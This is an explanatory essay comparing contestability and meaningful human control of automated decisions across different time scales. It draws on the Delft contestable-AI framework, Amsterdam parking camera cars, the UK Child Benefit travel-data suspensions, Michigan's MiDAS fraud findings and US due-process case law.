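# Meaningful human control and the contesting of automated decisions under different time pressures

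## What do contestability, meaningful human control and time pressure mean?

Contestability and meaningful human control are two requirements that researchers, lawmakers and campaigners place on the decisions computers make. A decision is contestable if the people it affects can challenge it and get an answer. A system is under meaningful human control if its behaviour responds to human reasons and if someone who understands it bears responsibility for what it does. Writing on contestability deals mostly with decisions about credit, welfare benefits and the removal of online posts, where there is often time to correct a mistake on appeal. Writing on meaningful human control began with weapons and spread to vehicles, where a person may have only seconds, or no time at all, to respond to a mistake.

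### Who acts

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes wholly or largely by itself, with or without a person's sign-off. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant or a claimant whose benefit stops. The human controller is the person inside the deploying organisation who can correct, override or stop the system, such as a caseworker in a benefits office or an operator watching a fleet of warehouse robots. The driver of a partly automated car only partly fits this definition, because the driver can override the system but does not work for the deploying organisation and is among the people a mistake would hurt.

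Contestability has a broad sense and a narrow one. Designers of contestable AI tend to use the broad sense, in which a system and its operators are open to challenge by affected people at every stage, from the first design choices to an appeal against a single outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it much more narrowly, as giving decision subjects information that can serve them "as a basis" for insisting that the operator withdraw a decision. The words "as a basis" imply that information achieves little without laws and procedures behind it. The definition also applies only to decisions that have already been made. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) likewise confines the term to reversing decisions, and separates it from recourse. A rejected borrower who thinks the refusal was a mistake is contesting it, while one who accepts that it was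 correct and wants to know how to qualify is seeking recourse.

The backward-looking definition includes challenges to decisions that have been made but have not yet taken effect, which is important for timing. For example, an agency may decide today to stop a payment next month, and a claimant may contest that decision this week, before the payment stops.

Meaningful human control has no agreed definition. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and say that United Nations talks on autonomous weapons took it up the following year. Their own account requires that people understand the system and can intervene in it, and that others can trace responsibility back to those people. A definition they take from earlier work on weapons also requires that humans can make informed choices "within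 adequate timeframes". The best-known philosophical version, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, has two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed, and tracing means that at least one person involved in its design or use understands it and can answer for it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines a related term, human oversight, as deliberate human activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and to intervene when its risks require it. Gaube and colleagues intend the definition to cover both time-critical decisions, such as those of autonomous vehicles, and deliberative ones in medicine and the courts. An organisation can assign overseers and still lack control. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make overseers responsible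 for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

Contestability concerns the person affected by a decision, while meaningful human control concerns the person overseeing it. The decision subject is usually outside the organisation, sees only the result, and cannot change anything directly. The human controller can change the result but may never meet the decision subject. A successful challenge needs both people, because someone inside the organisation has to act on it.

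### Four times

Researchers often sort cases of oversight into fast and slow, though the two are not really opposites. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) contrasts "dynamic, time-critical situations" such as the oversight of autonomous vehicles with "less time-pressured contexts" such as judicial AI. However, a judge with a full morning of bail hearings may also be badly short of time, even though no accident is imminent.

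"Time" can refer to at least four quantities, which is part of the difficulty. In one invented case, a benefits agency's software wrongly classifies a claimant as ineligible on 3 March and schedules the payments to stop on 1 April. In another, a car on a motorway brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist.

| Time | What sets it | Benefit stopped in error | Car braking in error |
|---|---|---|---|
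| Until the decision takes effect | The system's design, or the agency's calendar | 29 days | A fraction of a second |
| That a person needs to notice, understand and act | The difficulty of the case, the person's skill, the quality of the display | An hour's work on the file | Longer than the car takes to brake |
| That the organisation allots to each case | Staffing and targets | Ten minutes | None |
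| Until nobody can undo the harm | Events outside the system | Ten weeks, when the landlord evicts the claimant | A second or two, when the car behind hits |

Preventing the decision from taking effect and repairing the damage afterwards have separate deadlines. These are weeks apart in the benefits case. They almost coincide on the motorway, which may be why people who study vehicles can talk about a single "time available" without much risk of confusion.

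Nuclear engineers have an exact way of comparing the time a person has with the time that person needs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a method from 2022 for estimating how often plant operators fail at a task, starts a clock at the beginning of an event, such as a reactor shutting down. The window closes when the operators' action would no longer do any good. Operators do not get the whole window, because some of it passes before a cue appears and they acknowledge it:

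time available = whole window − delay before the cue

time required = time to detect, understand and decide + time to carry out the action

The action includes steps such as walking to the equipment and collecting tools. The time required and the time available both vary between occasions, so the method represents each as a probability distribution and calculates the chance that the first exceeds the second. In one of its illustrations, half of all crews get a portable generator working within 30 minutes and 95 percent do so within 40. If exactly 40 minutes were available, the remaining 5 percent would be too late.

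The method separates this chance of running out of time from the chance that a crew misreads or misjudges the situation even with adequate time. If the second chance were 2 percent, the overall probability of failure would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or about 7 percent. The distinction is also useful outside power stations because the two problems have different remedies. Better training may help a crew that misjudges, but a crew that runs out of time needs an earlier warning, a shorter task or a longer window. The claimant in the benefits case can also run short of time. If the agency's letter arrives on 28 March, most of the 29 days have gone before the claimant knows there is anything to dispute.

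EEMUA's *Operator Response Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines the term as the period between an alarm and the point at which someone must act to prevent the consequences. The name can mislead, because this is the time available to the operator, however quickly they react.

### Time-critical and under time pressure

An intervention is time-critical if it is useful only before a near deadline set by events. Whether a deadline counts as near depends on what the intervention involves. Ten minutes is enough time to close a valve but not to hear witnesses.

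A person is under time pressure when events or workload leave them less time than they need to make a judgement well. Psychologists and safety engineers often use the phrase for a feeling instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method, for example, treats time pressure as a sense of urgency, which may not match the actual situation. Defining it as a shortage of time seems better for judging whether somebody controls a decision, because a reviewer who calmly skims a file in two minutes has still had too little time.

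Either condition can occur without the other. A plant operator who has an hour to do a ten-minute job faces a real deadline but has enough time. If a caseworker gets ten minutes for an hour's work, there is too little time even though no outside event caused the shortage.

*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with pressure of the second kind. The researchers gave 109 people, mostly final-year medical students, 16 clinical questions. Participants answered first from their own knowledge and then again with a search engine for medical literature. The researchers cut off each search after three, six or nine minutes, although no patient was waiting.

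When participants reported having more than enough time, searching raised the share of correct answers from 36 to 65 percent. When they reported having too little, searching raised that share only from 31 to 41 percent, and they more often changed a right answer to a wrong one. Participants rated their own time on each question, so some of the gap probably reflects harder questions, which would both feel rushed and lead to more errors. Still, the result makes it plausible that a time limit imposed for purely administrative reasons can make a judgement worse, and that giving a hurried person more information does not necessarily correct it.

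### Gates, windows and limits set in advance

Engineers and lawyers commonly describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop" of an automated process, a spatial metaphor that people use loosely. Some researchers on human oversight now propose replacing it with a causal test, based on whether the output would occur if the person did nothing.

In an approval gate, an automated output takes effect only if a person approves it, so that person's contribution is a necessary part of the decision. If the output would occur without the person's contribution, their role is corrective. This arrangement is a veto window if they can still stop the output before it takes effect.

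When the human controller is slow, distracted or away from the desk, a gate holds the decision back, whereas a window lets it through. A slow controller therefore delays the decision at a gate but loses control of it at a window. Which is worse depends on the decision. Delay is a nuisance if the decision is to cut off a benefit, but it may be fatal if the decision is to brake.

Both arrangements appear on a much older ten-level scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The paper aims to provide a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts. From level seven upwards, it acts without waiting, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the human afterwards.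 On the causal test, the human stops being necessary to the outcome at level six, although the move from five to six is only one of the scale's nine steps in how much the machine does. The move from six to seven matters as much, because after it nobody can prevent an individual output.

Corrective involvement can also happen at different times. It is synchronous if a person can act before the output takes effect, asynchronous if the person examines and corrects outputs afterwards, and anticipatory if the person sets limits on the system beforehand. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes synchronous oversight as monitoring in real time with the ability to intervene immediately, which suggests a control room. The causal proposal instead requires that the person can act before the output takes effect, whether they have two seconds or two weeks to do so. A caseworker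 who can cancel the benefit stop at any point before 1 April has synchronous control over it. Gaube and colleagues similarly use "real-time" for a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a particular patient, a task that need not be rushed.

A single car can contain all of these arrangements. The driver's choice of destination is an approval gate, because the car cannot choose one itself. If the car signals a lane change and moves over a few seconds later unless the driver cancels, the driver has a veto window. If it also announces a new route ten minutes before the turn-off and takes it unless the driver objects, the driver has time to finish a conversation before responding, but the driver's causal position is the same as in the lane change. Emergency braking allows no synchronous involvement, because the brakes act before the driver could respond and waiting for approval would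 defeat the purpose. People can still decide in advance when the system may brake and how hard, and they can study the records afterwards and change the settings.

The test identifies a person's position but not whether they can make use of it. A two-second window formally counts as a veto window even if drivers need five seconds to grasp what is happening, so the test must be paired with a comparison of the time required and the time available. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* argues that a gate passed as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all. This matters in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and on its wording, having a person click "approve" might be enough to avoid the restriction. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and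 clicking alone would not meet that standard.

### The question

The best-known design framework for contestable AI assumes that human intervention is seldom urgent, and leaves urgent and extremely high-stakes cases to research on meaningful human control. This division groups urgency with high stakes, but a decision can have one without the other. A deportation order is slow but has grave consequences, while a spam filter acts instantly and its effects are mostly trivial. Stopping someone's benefit leaves weeks for a correction, but can still lead to an eviction that no later payment reverses. Do these differences justify two separate approaches, or do both kinds of case need the same things from the people involved, at different speeds?

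## Which decisions are frameworks for contestable AI designed for?

In 2022, Kars Alfrink, Ianus Keller, Gerd Kortuem and Neelke Doorn of Delft University of Technology published the framework that does not cover urgent cases. They hoped to give designers something more usable than a general principle, so they collected practical suggestions from existing papers and sorted them into features that a contestable system should have and practices that its developers should follow.

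*Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that includes the framework, reports that a database search for papers published between 2016 and 2021 found 1,600 records, and that following citations from the relevant papers added 1,128. After removing 21 duplicates, the group screened the remaining 2,707 records, assessed 126 papers in full and kept 19. To qualify, a paper had to discuss concrete properties that would help people contest a system. The group then used thematic analysis, which involves labelling passages of text, grouping similar ones and naming each group.

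The choice of search terms may have affected the result. The terms for contesting included "controversy", "debate", "disagreement" and "dispute", but not "override" or "takeover", so the search was unlikely to find papers about drivers taking over from an autopilot. The sample was probably already skewed towards slower decisions.

### Five features and the time they need

The Delft group did not sort the framework's five features by speed, but each carries its own assumption about time.

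Built-in safeguards limit what a system can do alone. One suggestion is to run every decision through a second automated system that belongs to an outside body. If the two systems disagree, a person reviews the case or an automated procedure settles it. The comparison could take milliseconds, as could a check against a fixed rule that forbids some action. The decision has to wait for human review only if the disagreement goes to a person.

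Interactive control lets a human controller, and sometimes the decision subject, correct or override a decision. People who cannot override the system directly may still be able to add information that it lacked, but this can prevent a mistake only if there is time before the output takes effect. The caseworker has 29 days before a benefit stops, but the driver has no time to add anything because the car is already braking.

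Decision subjects should learn from an explanation that a decision exists, how to challenge it, how the system reached it and why the operator considers it a good one. People need time to read and understand this, but the explanation can come after the decision, provided the organisation has recorded the inputs, the rules and the state of the model. Some explanations also include the system's level of confidence, which helps human controllers choose which cases to examine more closely and is most useful before the decisions take effect.

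The request for human review and intervention is the feature that depends most on time, because it can only follow a decision. Under the framework, decision subjects should be able to put their case and hear a reply from someone with the authority to change the result. They might have a representative, join with others in the same position, or talk to the decision-maker live. This process could easily take weeks, so it works only if the decision can wait or be undone. The framework's remedies are a new decision, a reversal and compensation, but not a pause during the review. If the harm is permanent, only compensation is still of use.

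Tools for scrutiny are documents and performance figures that let outsiders judge a system as a whole. An operator with secrets to protect might use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Individual decisions don't have to wait for this scrutiny, so a regulator could spend a year studying an emergency braking system that acts in a fraction of a second.

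### Six practices

The framework's practices cover the whole life of a system, from the first plans to daily use.

| Practice | Stage | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante safeguards | Planning | Assess likely harms; make contestability a condition for accepting the system; certify the organisation |
| Agonistic development | Planning, design and data collection | Let affected people argue over data, models and goals, for instance on a panel like a jury |
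| Quality assurance during development | Building and testing | Test for bias; try the system in realistic surroundings; revise it after feedback |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Daily use | Monitor outcomes for unfairness; learn from corrections and appeals |
| Risk mitigation | All stages | Teach people how the system works and where it fails |
| Third-party oversight | All stages | Give regulators, civil society groups or trusted intermediaries the means to audit |

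"Agonistic" comes from a school of political theory that treats conflict as a normal and useful part of democracy. The Delft group applied the idea to design. They expected everyone to agree on the procedure for settling disagreements, but not on each decision a system makes.

None of these practices depends on how quickly an individual decision takes effect. The parts of the framework that require slow decisions are therefore mainly overrides and requests for review, and much of the rest would also make sense for fast decisions.

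### The limits its designers set

The group assumed a generic setting for the framework, in which automated decisions have a "significant impact" on individuals or groups. They wrote that this covers a broad range but probably excludes extremely high-stakes cases such as lethal autonomous weapons. They also assumed that the "time-sensitivity of human intervention is relatively low", so the framework probably did not cover shared control of autonomous vehicles. For both kinds of case, they referred readers to research on meaningful human control.

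The framework, then, is meant for decisions that matter to people but are not urgent. The group expected it to work quite well in local public services in OECD countries, where they had done much of their research. Governments there have a duty of care towards citizens, and citizens have at least nominal democratic control over public bodies.

The group did not explain why high stakes should be a limit in their own right. One plausible reason is that a person killed by a weapon cannot appeal, but that is a problem of irreversibility, which also arises in public services. Alfrink lists child protection among the areas in which governments use AI. Decisions about removing a child from a family can be urgent, and wrongly removing a child or wrongly leaving one at home may do damage that no later review can repair. Some decisions in the area the framework was designed for therefore fit its assumptions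 poorly.

Even for decisions that can wait, the framework had little evidence behind it when it appeared. The group acknowledged that nobody had yet tested it in practice. Their sample of papers was small, many of the papers proposed measures that nobody had validated, and most were "context-free". The contexts that did feature in this literature were healthcare, smart cities and online content moderation, according to *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023).

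### Parking fines in Amsterdam

A parking fine looks like an ideal case for the framework. In January 2021, Amsterdam was one of 13 Dutch municipalities using camera cars to enforce parking rules. According to Alfrink and colleagues, at the time of their study, software there read the number plates of parked cars as the camera car drove past and looked them up in a national register of permits and payments. A driver who had not paid had five minutes from the scan to do so.

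After that, an inspector at the company that ran the system used four photographs to check that the software had read the plate correctly and to look for circumstances that excused the driver, such as unloading or waiting at a traffic light. If in doubt, the inspector sent a colleague on a scooter to look at the car. If there was no excuse, the municipal tax office looked up the owner and sent a fine. The owner then had six weeks to object through a website that also showed the photographs.

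This example has several of the framework's features. The inspector has interactive control through an approval gate, the photographs serve as part of an explanation, and people can request a review on the website. According to Alfrink, the city added the inspector's check only after the first deployment, when it became clear that some drivers deserved an exemption.

The photographs make this a slow decision. The car may be gone within minutes, but the inspector can examine the pictures without rushing, and the owner can look at the same evidence weeks later. The city can also refund a fine, although an owner who does not pay on time may face a much larger bill.

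Even so, parts of the procedure are time-critical. The colleague on the scooter can gather information only while the parked car is still there. The five minutes help a driver who is already opening a payment app, but do little for one who doesn't know that a camera car has passed.

The same cars also looked for stolen vehicles and for vehicles that the police or public prosecutor had an interest in. A match could prompt action by a national vehicle crime unit, possibly with the police. If the software misreads a plate in a parking case, the innocent owner receives a letter and can point to the photograph. If the misread plate matches a vehicle on one of the other lists, police might stop the driver the same afternoon, and an objection weeks later would not undo the stop. The same camera and the same error can lead to one decision that fits the framework and another that fits it badly, so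 it seems better to ask about the timing of each decision than to classify a whole system as urgent or non-urgent.

### What civil servants thought

Alfrink and colleagues wanted to find out what stood in the way of contestable public systems, so they made a two-minute film about an imaginary camera car that detects rubbish in the street. Residents in the film feel watched, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and its predictions become outdated. The residents ask for explanations, contact the city and discuss their concerns with an official. The city then improves the system. In 2022 the researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed them, usually for 30 to 45 minutes each.

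The researchers identified 13 challenges from the interviews and grouped them under civic participation, democratic control and the city's capacity. Several interviewees doubted that citizens knew enough to object effectively, or would even realise that an algorithm had played a part. One said that even colleagues had talked about a score of 0.8 on a technical measure of overlap as if it meant 80 percent accuracy. Others worried about "reporting inequality". Residents of affluent neighbourhoods already report more stray rubbish than residents of disadvantaged ones, so a city that adjusts its systems in response to complaints may serve the affluent neighbourhoods even better.

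Many of the practical obstacles concerned time. Interviewees expected that talking face to face with everyone who objected would often take too much labour. One compared this with freedom of information requests, where the responsible staff were two years behind. When an outside supplier ran a system, the city sometimes had to wait for a new tender before it could require changes, and contracts typically lasted three years. Moving a successful pilot into daily operation could easily take three to five years.

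These delays matter because an appeal corrects only one decision. Alfrink and colleagues propose a model with five loops. The first is individual appeals. In two others, people take part in developing a system and in making the policy behind it. In the last two, officials look for patterns across many appeals and report them to the developers and to the policymakers. The researchers found that Amsterdam had concentrated on individual appeals and on participation in development. Without the other loops, an owner may get a wrongful fine cancelled within weeks while the fault that caused it keeps producing fines for years.

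The interviews are better evidence about the city's organisation than about the needs of drivers and residents. All 17 participants were civil servants, ten of them worked in innovation and research, and they gave their first impressions of a film.

### What designers made of it

In a later study, Alfrink and colleagues tested whether designers could use the framework's ideas. They held five workshops at Dutch design agencies with a total of 18 practitioners. Participants received an infographic based on the framework and had about 40 minutes to improve a system that Amsterdam had developed to find illegal holiday rentals. When the city received a report of possible fraud, the system's software estimated how likely the fraud was. A civil servant then decided whether to investigate, officers visited the home, and a lawyer decided whether there was a violation. The city never completed its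 pilot of the system, partly because of the pandemic.

The workshops produced ten designs, in which the researchers identified nine mechanisms. They judged that four of these reflected the framework's central idea of giving people a way to dispute decisions. Most of the explanations in the designs covered how the system reached a result but not why the result was right. Although the practitioners had just heard a talk on contestability, two of their designs included an annual assessment of every resident with a provisional risk score, which is close to mass surveillance.

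Several designs would notify hosts when somebody reported them, and again when an official decided to investigate. Alfrink points out that it is still unclear whether notified hosts could halt the procedure before its next stage.

Suppose a neighbour reports a host on Monday and officers plan to visit on Thursday. The host has some influence over what happens if objecting postpones the visit until someone has considered the objection. Otherwise, the host has only had three days' warning. The notice creates a veto window only if the host has the power to stop the process and enough time to use it.

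An unlimited power to halt an investigation would let a host who was breaking the rules use the delay to hide evidence. One of the designs partly addresses this by showing the host a preview of the software's assessment and letting them offer to make amends. The city would drop the case if the neighbour who complained was satisfied. This might work for a dispute about noise, but it seems less suitable for protecting the city's housing supply, because other people also have an interest in the outcome.

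Some participants thought it better to prevent wrongful fines, because correcting them takes so much effort even when a human reviewer is easy to reach. One imagined someone who wanted a week's holiday and then spent a year proving that they lived at 1A, not 1B.

Neither study tested a working system with the people affected by its decisions. The workshops showed that designers could turn the framework into sketches, but not whether a host could get a wrong decision reversed or how long that would take.

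### Broad and narrow definitions

Researchers also disagree about what contesting a decision means. Alfrink and colleagues summarise several earlier accounts. Hirsch and colleagues (2017) described contestability as humans challenging machine predictions, with controllers able to intervene before a decision takes effect. Vaccaro and colleagues (2019) called it a "deep system property" and emphasised that it gives decision subjects a voice. Almada (2019) extended it to the design stage, when people can still dispute choices about data and models. Sarra (2020) thought human intervention was not enough unless the decision subject could exchange arguments with the person intervening. The framework also draws on Lyons and colleagues (2021), who asked who can contest, what they can contest and what type of review they need.

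These accounts differ in when contestation happens and how much time it needs. Intervening before a decision takes effect requires delaying that effect, whereas people can dispute a system's design before it makes any decisions. Sarra's version is probably the slowest, because both sides need time to respond to each other. The Delft framework draws on all of these accounts, which is partly why its definition is so broad.

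The two papers from 2026 that limit contestability to decisions already made reject this breadth. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* contrasts its definition with the Delft one and separates whether an organisation should use a model at all from whether the model judged a particular person wrongly. Developers have to show that the model is reliable in general, which takes statistical expertise. A decision subject has to find an error in one decision, usually without such expertise and against an organisation that may prefer the error to stay hidden. The two tasks require different information, which a single broad term can obscure.

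The narrow definition makes it easier to say what a person needs to succeed, but it leaves out a lot. For simplicity, the paper considers only fully automated decisions. An Amsterdam parking fine would be a more complicated case because an inspector checks it first.

The paper also distinguishes two standards of evidence. The triggering standard, which the paper adopts for its own definition, requires a person to show a serious possibility of error to start a review. The overturn standard requires enough evidence to change the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* concentrates on the harder task of overturning a decision and argues that common kinds of explanation cannot achieve it.

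Suppose a bank refuses Ana a loan, and she learns from an explanation that someone with almost identical finances would have received one. If people that similar should get the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the other person's approval. Ana has shown that there is an error near her case, which may justify a review, but she has not shown that the bank should lend her the money.

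Wrong data would give her a stronger case. If the bank has confused her with a namesake who has unpaid debts, and the model approves her once somebody corrects the record, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Relevant facts missing from the model's data can also be enough. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, for example, the student might produce earlier drafts. In the parking case, a misread number plate would be wrong data, and proof that the driver was unloading would supply a relevant fact missing from the payment register.

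The paper's remaining kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, and different choices can produce models that perform about equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Imagine that the bank trains 100 such models, of which 30 would approve Ana and 70 would refuse her. If her details justify approval, 70 of the models are wrong about her. If they justify refusal, 30 are wrong. A model chosen at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong:

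chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share approving, share refusing) = the smaller of (0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

This assumes that Ana's details are accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used. The paper treats such disagreement as one possible ground for overturning a decision. In Ana's case, it seems to justify a review rather than a reversal, since the refusal may still be correct. The bank would find the refusal much harder to defend if the models were almost evenly split.

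The difference between the standards affects timing. A person may be able to trigger a review soon after receiving an explanation, but overturning the decision may require access to stored data and a chance to test the model with corrected inputs. If the organisation carries out the decision in the meantime, an early review may not prevent the harm. Pausing the decision when the review starts would offer more protection.

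The choice of definition also affects how far contestability can extend to urgent cases. On the narrow definition, contesting a car's emergency braking has little point, because the decision can no longer be revoked by the time anyone objects. On the broad definition, a driver whose car braked for a nonexistent obstacle can still challenge the settings that caused it, and a successful challenge could protect other drivers. The Delft group left such vehicles out of their framework, but their definition would cover everything about them except intervention in the moment.

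## Can a challenge come too late when nothing about the decision was urgent?

The Delft framework covers decisions that can wait for a person to reconsider them. But someone affected by such a decision may be unable to wait even when the organisation can, as in the invented benefits case.

UK authorities in 2025 and Michigan authorities between 2013 and 2015 mistakenly stopped payments to thousands of people or demanded money back from them. Neither government was responding to an emergency.

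### Child Benefit and the missing return journeys

About 6.9 million families in the UK receive Child Benefit, and most people who move abroad lose their right to it. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, could not reliably tell who had left. A parent could claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turned 16. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC therefore began using travel records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry, in 2024.

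The Home Office compared claimants' details with airline passenger records and gave HMRC the names of those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC opened an enquiry, stopped the payments immediately and wrote to the claimant, who had one month to prove that they lived in the UK. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend. But the data match determined whose payments they considered.

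The match was often misleading. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records could include someone who had cancelled the trip. The first full rollout, which began in August 2025, used only flight data, so a parent who flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came back across the land border also seemed to have stayed abroad.

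By October, HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants. By the following April, it had confirmed that 59 percent of them were eligible and 38 percent were not. It settled 76 percent of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December. Because it opened no new enquiries after October, the other 7 percent, or roughly 990 claimants, must have waited about two months or longer.

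Eight weeks without Child Benefit costs a family with two children about £360 at current rates. HMRC paid arrears to people it found eligible, but the money can arrive after the rent was due. *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, published by The Detail, quotes a critic warning that even a short suspension could leave a low-income household in debt or reliant on food banks. It is unclear how many families this happened to, because HMRC could not tell the auditors how long claimants had waited on average and the auditors did not examine individual claims.

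HMRC had no particular reason to act that autumn rather than a month later. In the first rollout, the Home Office searched for absences over the previous five years, so some of the journeys may have been years old.

HMRC could also have avoided many of the mistakes by checking records it already held, without asking claimants anything. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that a person was still working in the UK, which removed 12 percent of the matches before anyone's payments stopped. HMRC dropped this step from the rollout because its temporary staff lacked the experience to do it. When it brought back a simpler version of the check in late October, it reinstated 5,327 claimants as a result, or 22 percent of the total.

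Since March 2026, claimants have had at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and those who miss that deadline have another month before HMRC makes a final decision. HMRC also restarted with 50 new enquiries a week, down from more than 5,000 in the busiest week of October 2025.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for discrepancies between employers' records and those of people who had claimed unemployment benefits. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the procedure in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper, and the system treated a failure to respond as intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice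 answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant denied any intent to deceive.

The claimant then had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS issued a demand for repayment with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the claimant did not pay, the state seized their tax refunds and took money directly from their wages.

The agency could take far longer to do its own part. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. An examiner opened a fraud case against her on 2 May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not respond. On 27 May 2015, 390 days after opening the case, the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits, which was perhaps careless but is weak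 evidence of fraud.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court accepted Grant Bauserman's allegations as true for the purposes of the appeal. On 3 December 2014, the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested before the deadline. On 16 June 2015, with his protest still unresolved after more than six months, the agency seized his tax refund. On 30 September, it declared its own finding void, and it later returned the money.

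Appeals were slow partly because there were so many of them. According to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016), the number of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

Most of the accusations were wrong. The error rate was 93 percent among more than 20,000 cases that the computer handled alone, according to the Associated Press (2017). Staff had played some part in a second group of cases, and the agency had by then reversed about 44 percent of those it had reviewed.

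People who missed the deadline to appeal were often innocent too. In its final review, the agency reviewed 62,784 penalty cases that nobody had appealed and overturned nearly 70 percent of them, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

Compensation took longer than the refunds. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, and they waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement (University of Michigan Ford School, 2024). Karl Williams, one of Bauserman's fellow plaintiffs, claimed that the state had not given him a fair chance to respond, but he lost his claim because he had missed a six-month deadline for notifying the state of it.

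### When the hearing must come first

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that welfare recipients must be able to appear in person and question hostile witnesses before their payments are stopped. New York City had given recipients seven days' notice and let them object in writing, but they could get an oral hearing only after the payments stopped. The Court reasoned that an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting for that hearing. The earlier hearing did not have to be a full trial, and the Court did not find seven days' notice too short in every case.

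Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before an oral hearing. It reasoned that recipients were more likely to have other resources because these benefits did not depend on financial need. It also reasoned that the decisions relied mostly on medical reports, which people can dispute in writing. Anyone who won at the later hearing would receive back payments.

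The wait for a final decision was more than a year. In a dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that George Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession after the benefits stopped. Back payments might not have reversed either loss.

The procedure in *Mathews* postponed the oral hearing, but people could still see the evidence and answer it in writing before their benefits stopped. HMRC's first rollout gave claimants no such chance. American constitutional law does not bind HMRC, but HMRC's procedure was harsher than the one that divided the Court in 1976.

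MiDAS did send a questionnaire first. However, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later found in Cahoo's case that the forms did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. The US Department of Labor had told the agency in September 2015 that claimants must be able to rebut an allegation before any finding of fraud. The agency's director disputed this reading of the rules, although she had already stopped the automatic findings.

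Other countries reach a similar position by different routes. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes best practice in Australian administrative law as warning a person that a decision is likely to go against them and letting them respond before it is made.

Emergencies are an exception to the requirement of a hearing before the government acts. In a 1908 case about a cold-storage company, the Supreme Court accepted that Chicago could seize and destroy food that inspectors judged rotten without first hearing the owner, who could sue afterwards. Holding a hearing first would have left time for the food to be sold and eaten. Because the exception depends on waiting being dangerous, not just inconvenient, it would be hard to apply to a two-year-old benefit payment.

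### The balance as an inequality

*Mathews* tells courts to weigh three things. They are the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of error together with how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including its costs. A simplified version is:

hear the person first if: reduction in the risk of error × interim harm > cost of delay

Interim harm here means the damage a wrong decision does before someone corrects it, excluding any that later repayment repairs. The cost of delay includes money the government pays out in the meantime and never recovers.

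The British figures can provide a rough example. Take 100 claimants, each receiving £44.95 a week for two children, of whom 59 are eligible and 38 are not. Suppose that HMRC waits four weeks for replies before suspending anyone, and that 50 of the 59 eligible claimants prove their case in that time. The risk of wrongly suspending a claimant then falls by 50 percentage points. Meanwhile, HMRC pays each ineligible claimant another £179.80. If it recovers none of this, and handling the replies costs the same either way, the average cost per claimant is:

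0.38 × £179.80 ≈ £68

Hearing people first is worthwhile if:

0.50 × interim harm > £68, so interim harm > about £137

One missed rent payment could easily do more than £137 of lasting damage, while a comfortable family might hardly notice the gap. If HMRC later recovers half of the overpayments, the threshold falls to about £68. We can't tell from HMRC's compensation payments whether the damage to most families was above or below the threshold, because it offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026, it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200, or about £63 each.

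A good check of payroll records beforehand spares many eligible people without waiting for their replies, but it also somewhat weakens the case for a hearing. If HMRC had first set aside the 22 claimants in every 100 whom the check later cleared, 37 eligible and 38 ineligible people would have remained, along with three undecided cases. Waiting for replies would then have cost more per claimant and protected fewer people, though a hearing may still be justified.

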